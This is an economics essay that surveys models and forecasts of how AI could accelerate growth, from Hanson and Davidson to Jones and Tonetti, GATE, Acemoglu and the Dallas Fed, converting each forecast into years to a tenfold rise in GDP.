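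In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a still faster mode of growth is possible. But the paper extrapolates from two or three transitions, and its results depend heavily on how one describes those transitions. A second version of Hanson's model, which adds the phases together, fits the data almost as well. It gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years, so a tenfold rise could take from two months to 13 years.

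The predicted dates are equally imprecise. The preferred version put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The second version gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, and 2162 if Hanson also counted the earlier growth of animal brains as a mode. The preferred version also implied that growth would gradually rise to more than 11 percent a year as the industrial mode took over, with the halfway point in 2020. World growth has since stayed at 3 to 4 percent in normal years. Hanson's idea that growth comes in phases may still be right, but the detailed predictions from this fit have been poor.

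### Davidson's case for 30 percent growth by 2100

The main argument in Davidson's report is that if AI could replace human workers in research as well as production, extra output could again pay for extra "minds", and the feedback that drove past acceleration would restart. This argument does not depend on extrapolating any of these curves. Standard growth models, including those that economists built to explain the steady growth of the 20th century, mostly predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour well enough.

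A second argument does not depend on trusting any such model. Growth has increased greatly in the past, and if nobody understands why, nobody can rule out another increase. Davidson also points out that steady growth is surprisingly hard to derive, because most models that try to explain technological progress produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value. In the equation above, b must be exactly zero. If it is slightly higher, growth eventually explodes, and if it is slightly lower, growth fades. This makes the record of steady growth look more like a phase that could end, although Davidson also discusses a model in which market forces keep growth steady without such a coincidence.

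Davidson puts the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time for explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30 percent, and the chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Multiplying these gives a chance of more than 10 percent. That is a lower bound, and the report's best estimate is about 30 percent. Much of the uncertainty about AI has narrowed since the report came out in 2021, so the second probability, that such AI would cause explosive growth, now matters more. Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow.

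Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether information technology was pushing the US economy towards explosive growth, using trends in productivity, wages and investment. On data up to 2014, five gave evidence against it. In the other two, the trends were moving towards explosive growth, but so slowly that it would arrive only around 2100. Davidson took these results seriously and concluded that explosive growth was unlikely before about 2040, but that the tests provide little evidence about the decades after that.

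### Ratios or percentage points

Davidson treats the rise in growth from 0.3 to 3 percent as a precedent for another tenfold increase. Jones, who thinks 30 percent growth very unlikely, replies that the ratio depends almost entirely on the starting figure. If early growth was 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same logic growth of 300 percent would have a precedent. If early growth was zero, the ratio is infinite. Whichever starting figure is right, growth has risen by about three percentage points, so there is a precedent for a rise of that size but not for anything like the 27 points needed to reach 30 percent.

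Jones also considers what would happen if income per person grew by 30 percent a year for 25 years. People would be about 700 times as rich (Jones rounds this up to 1,000). Average US income today is only about 100 times the starvation threshold, so Americans' income has risen tenfold twice in all of human history and would have to do so nearly three more times in the next 25 years. People would have to replace most equipment and infrastructure every few years, and the owners of the old equipment would try to block the change.

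Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive and relies on it less as a result, but offers a counterexample with two economists in 1600, when growth had already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. One says another tenfold increase is possible. The other says growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist would have been right. Davidson also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of world output, which rules out ratios based on a starting rate near zero.

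Davidson responds to the practical difficulty by arguing that some large increases in output would need little new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times world output per person. Raising everyone to that level within 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. This is Russell's catch-up argument with a much richer target, and it is less convincing for that target because the consumption of the very rich includes large houses, land and other people's labour.

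The example from 1600 is a good reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth as unprecedented. It is weak evidence that such growth will happen, because Davidson chose the date knowing what came next. An economist who used the same reasoning in 1910 to predict another tenfold increase in the growth rate would have been wrong for more than a century. By Davidson's dates, growth took about 6,400 years to go from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and about 500 more to reach 3 percent. If the next interval had shrunk by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30 percent by about 1940. Jones's measure in percentage points would have given a poor forecast in 1600, and Davidson's ratio gave a poor one for the 20th century. The choice between them depends on whether the cause of the earlier acceleration returns.

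### How long steady growth can last

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky argues that even growth of 2 percent a year, which seems normal today, cannot last another ten thousand years. At that rate output rises tenfold every 116 years, so after ten thousand years it would be about 10^86 times its present level. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80, so each atom would have to support about a million times the world economy's current output.

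No law of physics directly forbids this, because GDP measures value rather than weight, and people might come to value the same atoms much more highly. But it is hard to imagine what could make a single atom worth a million times what the world now produces in a year. Steady growth must therefore end at some point, and ten thousand years is no longer than the period Roodman's data cover.

The argument does not show when growth will change, or whether it will speed up, fade away or end in a collapse. The limit is also too distant to affect this century. At 2 percent a year, world output would rise only 4.3-fold between 2026 and 2100, less than one of the 86 tenfold rises. At 30 percent a year, all 86 would take about 750 years, so explosive growth is possible within the limit this century but could not continue for many centuries.

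## What would have to happen for AI to shorten the time

Machines, buildings and know-how can grow in step with the economy because people can spend part of each year's output on more of them. They can't buy more workers in the same way. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarises Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments, describes labour as probably the only key input with this limitation. AI could remove the limitation by letting machines build more machines without human help, by making a large part of today's work nearly free, or by taking over research.

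### Machines that build machines

Suppose an economy saves a share s of its output Y and spends it on new capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), while a share d of the existing capital K wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate

g = s(Y/K) − d

The world produces about 33 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. If it saves 25 percent of that output and 5 percent of capital depreciates each year, capital grows by 3.3 percent a year.

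If the number of workers and the technology stay the same, output grows more slowly than capital. Economists call this diminishing returns. A second lathe, for example, adds little to what one worker can produce. When capital earns a third of all income, as it roughly does today, doubling it raises output by only about 26 percent. Output per unit of capital then falls from 0.33 to 0.21, and the same saving rate makes capital grow by just 0.25 percent a year.

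If machines could do everything workers do, doubling the machines would double output. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, would stay constant, and growth could continue at s(Y/K) − d indefinitely without new inventions. Trammell and Korinek interpret Y/K in this case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, in their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025).

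But at today's ratio, growth would still be only 3.3 percent. Removing the labour bottleneck keeps growth from fading, but for growth to be fast, the machines must also be productive relative to their cost. The table shows how productive they must be, assuming 5 percent depreciation.

| Growth per year | Y/K needed if people save 25% | Y/K needed if people save 50% | Time to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
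| 3.3% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 70 years |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 24 years |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.6 years |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 8.8 years |
| 100% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 years |

For an economy that saves 25 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent a year, its capital has to produce output worth its own cost in under nine months, instead of about three years today. If the new capital is mostly computer chips that last five years, depreciation is closer to 20 percent a year, and the required ratio of annual output to capital rises from 1.4 to 2.0. More saving helps, but not enough by itself, because at today's ratio even an economy that invested all its output would grow by only 28 percent a year.

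Machines may also keep improving. If the ratio of output to capital (Y/K) starts at 0.6 and rises by 3 percent a year, output grows by 13 percent in the first year and faster each year after that. The tenfold rise then takes about 14 years instead of 24. Trammell and Korinek describe this as robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

The switch to such machines does not require a sudden breakthrough. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages would eventually make robots profitable even if the robots never improved. If wages grew 2 percent a year, a robot that costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces would break even in about 116 years. If the robot's cost also fell by 10 percent a year, it would break even in about 18 years.

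### Saving, customers and raw materials

Moll and Imas accept all this as theory. A textbook growth model with automation added can produce an explosion, they write, and nothing in standard theory keeps growth in single digits. They also think the explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. But Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold together:

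1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on whatever gets automated.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and so makes technology grow explosively.

Some of the five are probably unnecessary. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, so automated research would help but isn't essential. The formula can also be used to estimate the delay from cyber incidents, which act like extra depreciation. If they destroyed 5 percent of all capital every year, growth of 30 percent would fall to 25 percent, and the tenfold rise would take 10.3 years instead of 8.8. For an economy growing at 10 percent, the same damage would double the time to 47 years.

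The assumption about customers and investment is harder to dismiss, because people choose s. When machines earn high returns, people might save more to profit from them, or save less because they already feel rich. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating as long as machines keep improving. The outcome is less certain in less extreme cases. A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde gives annual growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). A tenfold rise would take 21 years at the first rate and 106 at the second.

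High saving could also slow innovation. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) points out in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, that automation on this scale would raise the share of output that goes into investment. AI developers might then earn too little from a shrinking consumer market to keep innovating. If saving rose from 25 to 50 percent of output at once, consumer spending would fall by a third. At 20 percent annual growth, though, it would return to its old level in a little over two years and keep rising. The demand problem is therefore most serious at the start, when investors have to build before the customers exist.

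Erdil and Besiroglu count scarce physical inputs among the most important objections to explosive growth. Building more machines does not create more land, ores or energy. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. A tenfold increase in energy use would still leave it below one five-hundredth of that rate.

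Limited resources could still slow growth without stopping it. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If that share falls from 67 percent to the 5 percent that land earns, and technology grows 1 percent a year, output grows 20 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent.

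This is a long-run rate, and the economy may take generations to approach it. If machines took over all labour tomorrow but output per unit of capital were still a third, with saving and depreciation as above, growth would start at about 4 percent and reach only about 7 percent after four decades. The first tenfold rise would take about 41 years, rather than the 12 that the long-run rate suggests. How soon AI produces a fast rise depends mainly on how few resources machines need to make other machines.

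### How fast factories could copy themselves

Today's ratio of output to capital may be a poor guide to what an automated economy could achieve. Much of the world's capital is houses, roads, shops and offices, which do not produce more machines. Growing as fast as possible would mean investing instead in mines, steelworks, power stations, chip plants and robot factories.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own capital. It finds that, with no other improvement in technology, the economy could double in about a year, and so grow tenfold in about 3.3 years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar reply to sceptics in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that fast-replicating robots and factories could sustain growth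 that a human workforce could not.

The one-year figure is a maximum that assumes an economy concentrated on self-replication. Because it relies only on existing production methods, it is evidence against the claim that physical production is inherently too slow for explosive growth. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen, because most people would want some of the output as housing, food and medical care, and the calculation assumes robots that can do every manual job in a mine or a chip plant.

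Hardware would probably limit growth even with excellent software, because copying a program takes seconds but every additional robot needs motors, metal and electricity. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the bottleneck after full automation to be the physical capital that AI needs, such as computing hardware and robots.

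### When part of the economy becomes free

AI is likely to take over some tasks long before others. The gain from partial automation depends on how well abundant tasks can substitute for scarce ones.

Suppose 100 workers make a product that requires many tasks in fixed proportions, so that none can replace another. AI then does the tasks of 90 workers for free. If those 90 move to the remaining tasks, ten times as many people do them and output rises tenfold. If they stay where they are, output doesn't rise, because the other ten workers produce no more than before.

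In general, let a share x of spending become free while the remaining tasks do not improve. Write σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is zero when tasks combine in fixed proportions. For an economy in which labour is the only input and workers are equally good at every task, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ)) if workers move freely to the remaining tasks

(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ)) if they stay where they are

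If workers can move freely between tasks, the gain is 1/(1 − x) when σ is zero and 1/(1 − x)² when σ is 0.5. In the second case, one factor of 1/(1 − x) comes from having more people on each remaining task, and the other comes from producers substituting free tasks for scarce ones. The table shows how much of the economy has to become free for a tenfold rise.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Share that must become free if workers move | Share that must become free if workers stay |
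|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | no share is enough |
| 0.3 | 80% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 78% |

Free movement of workers between occupations is a strong assumption. An accountant who loses work to AI can't become an electrician right away, and may never become a good one. The assumption is more reasonable over 30 years, when young people can choose different careers, than over nine.

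How fast AI automates tasks matters as much as the share it eventually automates. With an elasticity of 0.3, AI would have to make about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks free each year for real GDP to rise tenfold in nine years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of remaining tasks a year since 1950.

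### The weak-link argument

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the Baumol effect to AI and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. (Two economists called Jones co-wrote the 2019 paper: Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, and Charles Jones, who wrote the 2026 paper with Christopher Tonetti.)

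In their examples, even extreme automation raises GDP only modestly. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI did all the work software now does, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 0.9 percent at their preferred 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 19 percent at 0.3 (the paper gives 18), or nearly nine years of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year.

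These examples assume that workers stay in their current tasks. If everyone whose cognitive work became free moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the formula gives a gain of 78 percent instead of 19. Whether permanent weak links would prevent a tenfold rise also depends on this assumption. Suppose that AI makes 95 percent of the economy free but never affects the other 5 percent. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if workers stay and 72-fold if they move.

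The choice of elasticity has better support. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 on average, and other studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model, these figures are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of US business income rose to about 4.3 percent in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if cheap computing could not easily replace other inputs. But those computers mostly needed people to operate them, and AI that can also do the operator's job might be a much better substitute.

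### Two models, two speeds

Jones and Tonetti first try to measure what automation did in the past. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that in American business since 1950, the productivity of machines relative to workers has risen by at least 3.6 percent a year at the tasks machines do. Without new automation after 1950, the economy would have had 87 percent less TFP growth up to 2023.

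At 3.6 percent a year, a newly automated task takes about 64 years to become ten times cheaper relative to human labour. At the computer industry's rate of 9.5 percent, it takes 24 years. The examples in which AI makes tasks free leave out this delay.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in business generally, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this faster case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income per person rises tenfold in a little over 90 years in the slower case and about 28 in the faster one, compared with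 116 at a steady 2 percent.

Both simulations begin in 2020, and the faster one starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual trend. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the paper, puts growth in the paper's fastest scenario at 13 percent in 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because AI would automate tasks sooner than Jones assumes.

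Measuring the past speed of automation is the weakest part of the paper. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true automation rate is half the tool's estimate, the estimated lead of machines over workers falls from at least 3.6 percent a year to at least 0.1 percent.

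The long-run forecast is just as sensitive. It depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly automation and ideas reinforce each other. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one and the population grows at a rate n, growth settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

The general business case has Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, so economic growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but this takes centuries. Halving the automation rate cuts Φ to about 0.57 by the paper's approximate formula, which lowers long-run growth to 1.3 percent a year. The claim that growth will accelerate slowly is more secure than either of these long-run rates.

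Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, *GATE* (2025), produces much faster growth. It links investment in computing power and better algorithms to the share of tasks that AI can do, then calculates the effect on output, which pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default version can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth can exceed 30 percent a year only once AI can do about 50 to 70 percent of those tasks.

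The default version of GATE assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's value. At 0.6, making 30 percent of the economy free through automation raises output about 2.5-fold if workers move freely. Spread over five years, that gain alone amounts to growth of 20 percent a year. At 0.3, the same automation raises output by two-thirds, or 11 percent a year. The two models' results differ partly because of the elasticity, but more because of the pace of automation, which GATE derives from investment in AI and Jones and Tonetti derive from history.

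Potlogea and Ho tested three changes that might slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three changes in place, the economy grows 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still grows explosively near full automation. At a steady 12 percent, a tenfold rise would take about 20 years.

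However, the model's default forecast for 2027 is growth of 23 percent, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The IMF expects 3.4 percent. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of its output, because AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. The largest single plan Potlogea and Ho mention, OpenAI's Stargate project, was for $500 billion. They think the gap is partly due to underinvestment, but concede that investors may be accounting for something the model omits.

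It leaves out the time businesses need to adopt AI, the difficulty of building robots for manual work and the market power of AI firms. It also leaves out some things that would speed up growth, such as advances in technology outside AI. The results are good evidence that growth could become very fast well before full automation, if capable AI arrives quickly and firms put it to use. They provide little evidence about when either will happen.

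### Work that people want humans to do

Some tasks may stay with people even if machines can do them. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on human involvement. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as possible examples, and compare them to horses, which people still pay for a century after the car replaced them. Erdil and Besiroglu include a preference for human work in their list of objections.

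Moll and Imas include this in their assumption about spending, along with messy jobs that resist automation. As spending shifted towards these slow-growing services, their weight in real GDP would keep rising, as with Trammell's string quartets.

The earlier table shows how large this human sector must be to prevent a tenfold rise in output. With free movement of workers and an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is 20 percent of today's spending. If people insist on human labour for less than that, output can still rise tenfold, though most of the workforce would become carers, performers and teachers. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is about a third of the economy. These limits assume that human services do not improve, which is probably too pessimistic, since a teacher with an AI assistant may teach better.

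### When AI does the research

The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, bases its objection to explosive growth on the fact that new ideas have become harder to find. Its paper *The limits to explosive growth* cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort over the same period just to keep growth steady.

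Jones and Tonetti use the same research to set their equation for new ideas. Leaving out a constant, with R for research effort and A for the level of technology, it reads

growth rate of A = R/A³

Each time technology doubles, it takes eight times the research effort to keep progress at the same speed. So far, that effort has had to come from a larger population or from a larger share of people working in research.

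AI could speed up growth through two feedback loops. Better technology makes AI researchers more capable, and higher output pays for more of them. To illustrate the second loop, suppose output doubles and research spending doubles with it. If technology rises with the cube root of research spending, it ends up about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. That raises output by about 26 percent directly, and some of the extra output goes into new capital, which raises output further.

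If capital earns a third of income, the total gain is 41 percent. That is less than the original doubling, so the loop loses strength. If machines have taken over enough work that capital earns 80 percent, the total gain is 3.2-fold, and each round is larger than the one before. In this simplified version, growth becomes explosive when capital's share exceeds two-thirds. Weak links make that condition harder to meet, because spending on automated tasks tends to fall as they become cheap. Capital can keep a high share only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

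Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse both loops in an economy with several kinds of research, where progress in one field raises productivity in others. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research in other fields leads within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

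Software is the natural place for such a loop to start, since a better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers at once, and nobody has to build a factory. It accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent. For a loop based only on better chip technology it gives about 65 percent, and for one based only on producing more chips about 80 percent. (Halperin and Thomas Houlden, both co-authors of the 2026 paper, did the mathematical work behind these judgements.)

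But a hundred times as many researchers may not do a hundred years' work in one year, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes this objection to the simplest models of self-improving AI, which infer the strength of the loop from past growth in software quality and research effort. If the speed of research rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers make research ten times as fast. In the simplified loop above, capital's share would then have to exceed five-sixths instead of two-thirds.

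AI researchers also need chips for their experiments and data to train on. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that limits on either could slow software progress. The slowest steps in research also limit its overall pace. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

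Successfully speeding up AI research would not necessarily raise GDP tenfold. Trammell and Korinek find that growth may remain limited if research is automated but production is not. The 5 percent automation elsewhere in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is small, but it connects software to other technology. Without that connection, an AI laboratory could improve its models a thousandfold while houses and operations cost about as much as before.

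### Adoption and regulation

Businesses have to reorganise before they can use what AI can do, and governments may stop them. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy. They regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. If growth continued at that rate, a tenfold rise in real GDP would take 47 to 59 years, which would already be a great acceleration for an advanced economy.

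Erdil and Besiroglu also list regulation. Governments could require human doctors, drivers or lawyers, restrict the building of power stations and data centres, or halt the most capable systems. But the restrictions would have to cover most of the world economy to delay a worldwide tenfold rise for long. Suppose countries with half of world output block automation and keep growing by 3 percent a year, while the others grow by 30 percent. World output would still rise tenfold in about 11 years, compared with just under nine if everyone automated. The faster-growing half probably could not grow as quickly if it depended on the other half for minerals, chips or customers, but a few permissive countries with their own supplies could offset much of the delay from restrictions elsewhere.

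An agreement among all the major economies would be far more effective, as would similar rules that countries adopted separately out of the same fear. Governments might or might not keep to such rules when breaking them could bring explosive growth, and growth models can't be used to predict that political choice. After considering regulation, physical inputs, the preference for human work and several other objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth from AI by the end of the century at about even.

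## AI growth scenarios converted into years

Predictions of AI's effect on growth come in different units. Some give a percentage gain in output after ten years, others an addition to yearly growth, and others a growth rate with no end date. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen predictions, ranging from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. Converting each into a change in the time to a tenfold rise in real GDP makes them comparable, but the result depends on how long each author expects the faster growth to last.

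A boost to growth that ends after ten years leaves GDP higher but returns growth to its earlier rate, so it brings the tenfold rise forward by the same number of years whether it comes in the 2030s or the 2050s. Unless a source uses another baseline, the conversions assume growth of 2 percent a year for the United States, where a tenfold rise takes 116 years, and 3 percent for the world, where it takes 78.

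### Level gains

The best-known low estimate is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years, the saving in labour costs on each task, and labour's share of total costs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

AI thus takes on 4.6 percent of all tasks and raises total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71 percent over the decade. Acemoglu cuts this to less than 0.53 percent because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. GDP rises more than TFP because firms also invest. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Acemoglu puts the ten-year gain in US GDP at 0.93 to 1.16 percent, or 1.4 to 1.56 percent with a large investment boom. These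 gains would bring the tenfold rise forward by six to nine months.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a median of 0.68 extra percentage points of TFP growth a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's 0.07. They read the evidence on each input differently, and the formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate differences in each produce a large difference in the result. For example, if the first three inputs were each 2.1 times as large as Acemoglu's, the result would be more than nine times as large. AI would then affect 42 percent of tasks instead of 20, firms would automate about half of those instead of a quarter, and automation would save 57 percent of the labour costs of those tasks instead of 27.

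As a check, Aghion and Bunel compared AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 1.3 points if it matched Europe's electrification in the 1920s. Over ten years, an extra 0.68 to 1.3 points of annual growth would bring a tenfold rise in real GDP forward by three to six years. The investment that follows the productivity gains would add somewhat more to growth.

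Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, a small part of what AI can do today. Korinek and colleagues, whose model of the US economy appeared earlier, estimate that AI already did about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. Even their mildest scenario has AI doing 4 percent by 2030, close to the share Acemoglu expected after a decade. But this mainly suggests that the same small gain will arrive sooner. To get Aghion and Bunel's result, AI would also have to do much more of the work or save much more on each task.

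Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached results between these two. They allowed for gains in one industry that lower costs in others, and for the Baumol shift in spending towards slowly improving industries. In 2024 they estimated that AI would raise annual growth in American output per worker by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points for a decade, which would bring the tenfold rise forward by two to four years. A 2025 update raised the upper figure to 1.3 points for countries that use AI heavily, such as the United States and Britain. The estimated gains in several other big economies were up to 50% smaller.

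The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects AI's effect on the US economy over an unusually long period, to 2075. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades. GDP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. Even the 2075 gain would shorten the time to a tenfold rise in GDP by less than two years. The estimate leaves out new products and improvements in quality.

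In one of the larger forecasts, Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years, which would shorten the time to a tenfold rise by about two years. For the United States, it considered a productivity gain of 15 percent, which would shorten that time by seven years. The ten-year period starts only once businesses have widely adopted AI, which delays the gain but doesn't change the number of years saved.

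Investment can greatly enlarge the effect of AI productivity gains on GDP. A 2024 study from the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which compounds to about 16 percent. In its model, firms respond by investing more, and GDP ends up almost 30 percent higher, which would shorten the time to a tenfold rise by 13 years.

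### The Dallas Fed's two paths

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in 2025, Wynne and Derr chart possible futures for US output per person, which has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870. At that rate it takes 122 years to rise tenfold. In the scenario they call more reasonable, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for the next decade. Readers could easily mistake this gain in the level of output for a permanent change in its growth rate. The chart also includes a technological singularity, in which machines produce everything and scarcity ends, and human extinction, but Wynne and Derr see little evidence for either.

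Moneywise gives the growth rate on the AI path as 2.1 percent, although 1.9 plus 0.3 is 2.2, possibly because of rounding. How long the higher rate lasts matters more. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, describes it as 2.1 percent for ten years, which would bring the tenfold rise forward by about a year. Adding the full 0.3 points for a decade would bring it forward by 19 months. A reader who took 2.1 percent as a permanent rate would calculate a gain of nearly 12 years.

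The dollar figures are consistent with a temporary boost to growth. Wynne and Derr write that the boost would leave output per person "only a few thousand dollars" higher in 2050, and Moneywise puts the gap at about $2,900. At today's prices, $2,900 is about 2 percent of the output per person that the 1.9 percent path would give in 2050. If growth stayed at 2.1 percent until 2050, the gap would be about 5 percent.

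The 0.3 points are the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that reaches 3.0, with a median of 1.5. If the boost lasted ten years, the median would bring the tenfold rise in GDP about eight years sooner, and the top of the range about 15 years sooner. Using the lowest figure explains much of why the Dallas Fed's AI path looks so close to the past trend.

### Lasting additions to growth

Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek are among the few authors who claim that AI will add to growth permanently. In a scenario published in 2023, they assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive. Cognitive work is about 60 percent of the economy, so output rises by 18 percent over ten years. These workers also produce more new ideas, which permanently adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth.

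At the baseline productivity growth rate of 1.5 percent, a tenfold rise takes 155 years. The 18 percent gain alone would shorten that by 11 years, and the extra percentage point of growth alone by 61. Together they would cut the time to about 87 years. The extra point, which comes from a faster flow of ideas, therefore matters far more than the direct gain, but it is also more speculative because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

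Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to DICE, a standard model of the world economy and climate. Without AI, growth in world output per person slows to 1.8 percent a year by 2100, and a tenfold rise at that rate takes 129 years. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth settles at about 2.1 percent, and a tenfold rise takes 111 years. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100, and a tenfold rise at that rate takes 57 years.

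Two other predictions are for similar growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted 3 to 5 percent in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. The 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas use as a baseline covers only the next 10 to 15 years. If growth averaged 4.5 percent for 15 years and then returned to 2 percent, a tenfold rise would take 98 years, compared with 52 years if growth stayed at 4.5 percent.

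### Double-digit and explosive growth

Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Real GDP would rise tenfold in 24 years at 10 percent and in 16.5 years at 15 percent.

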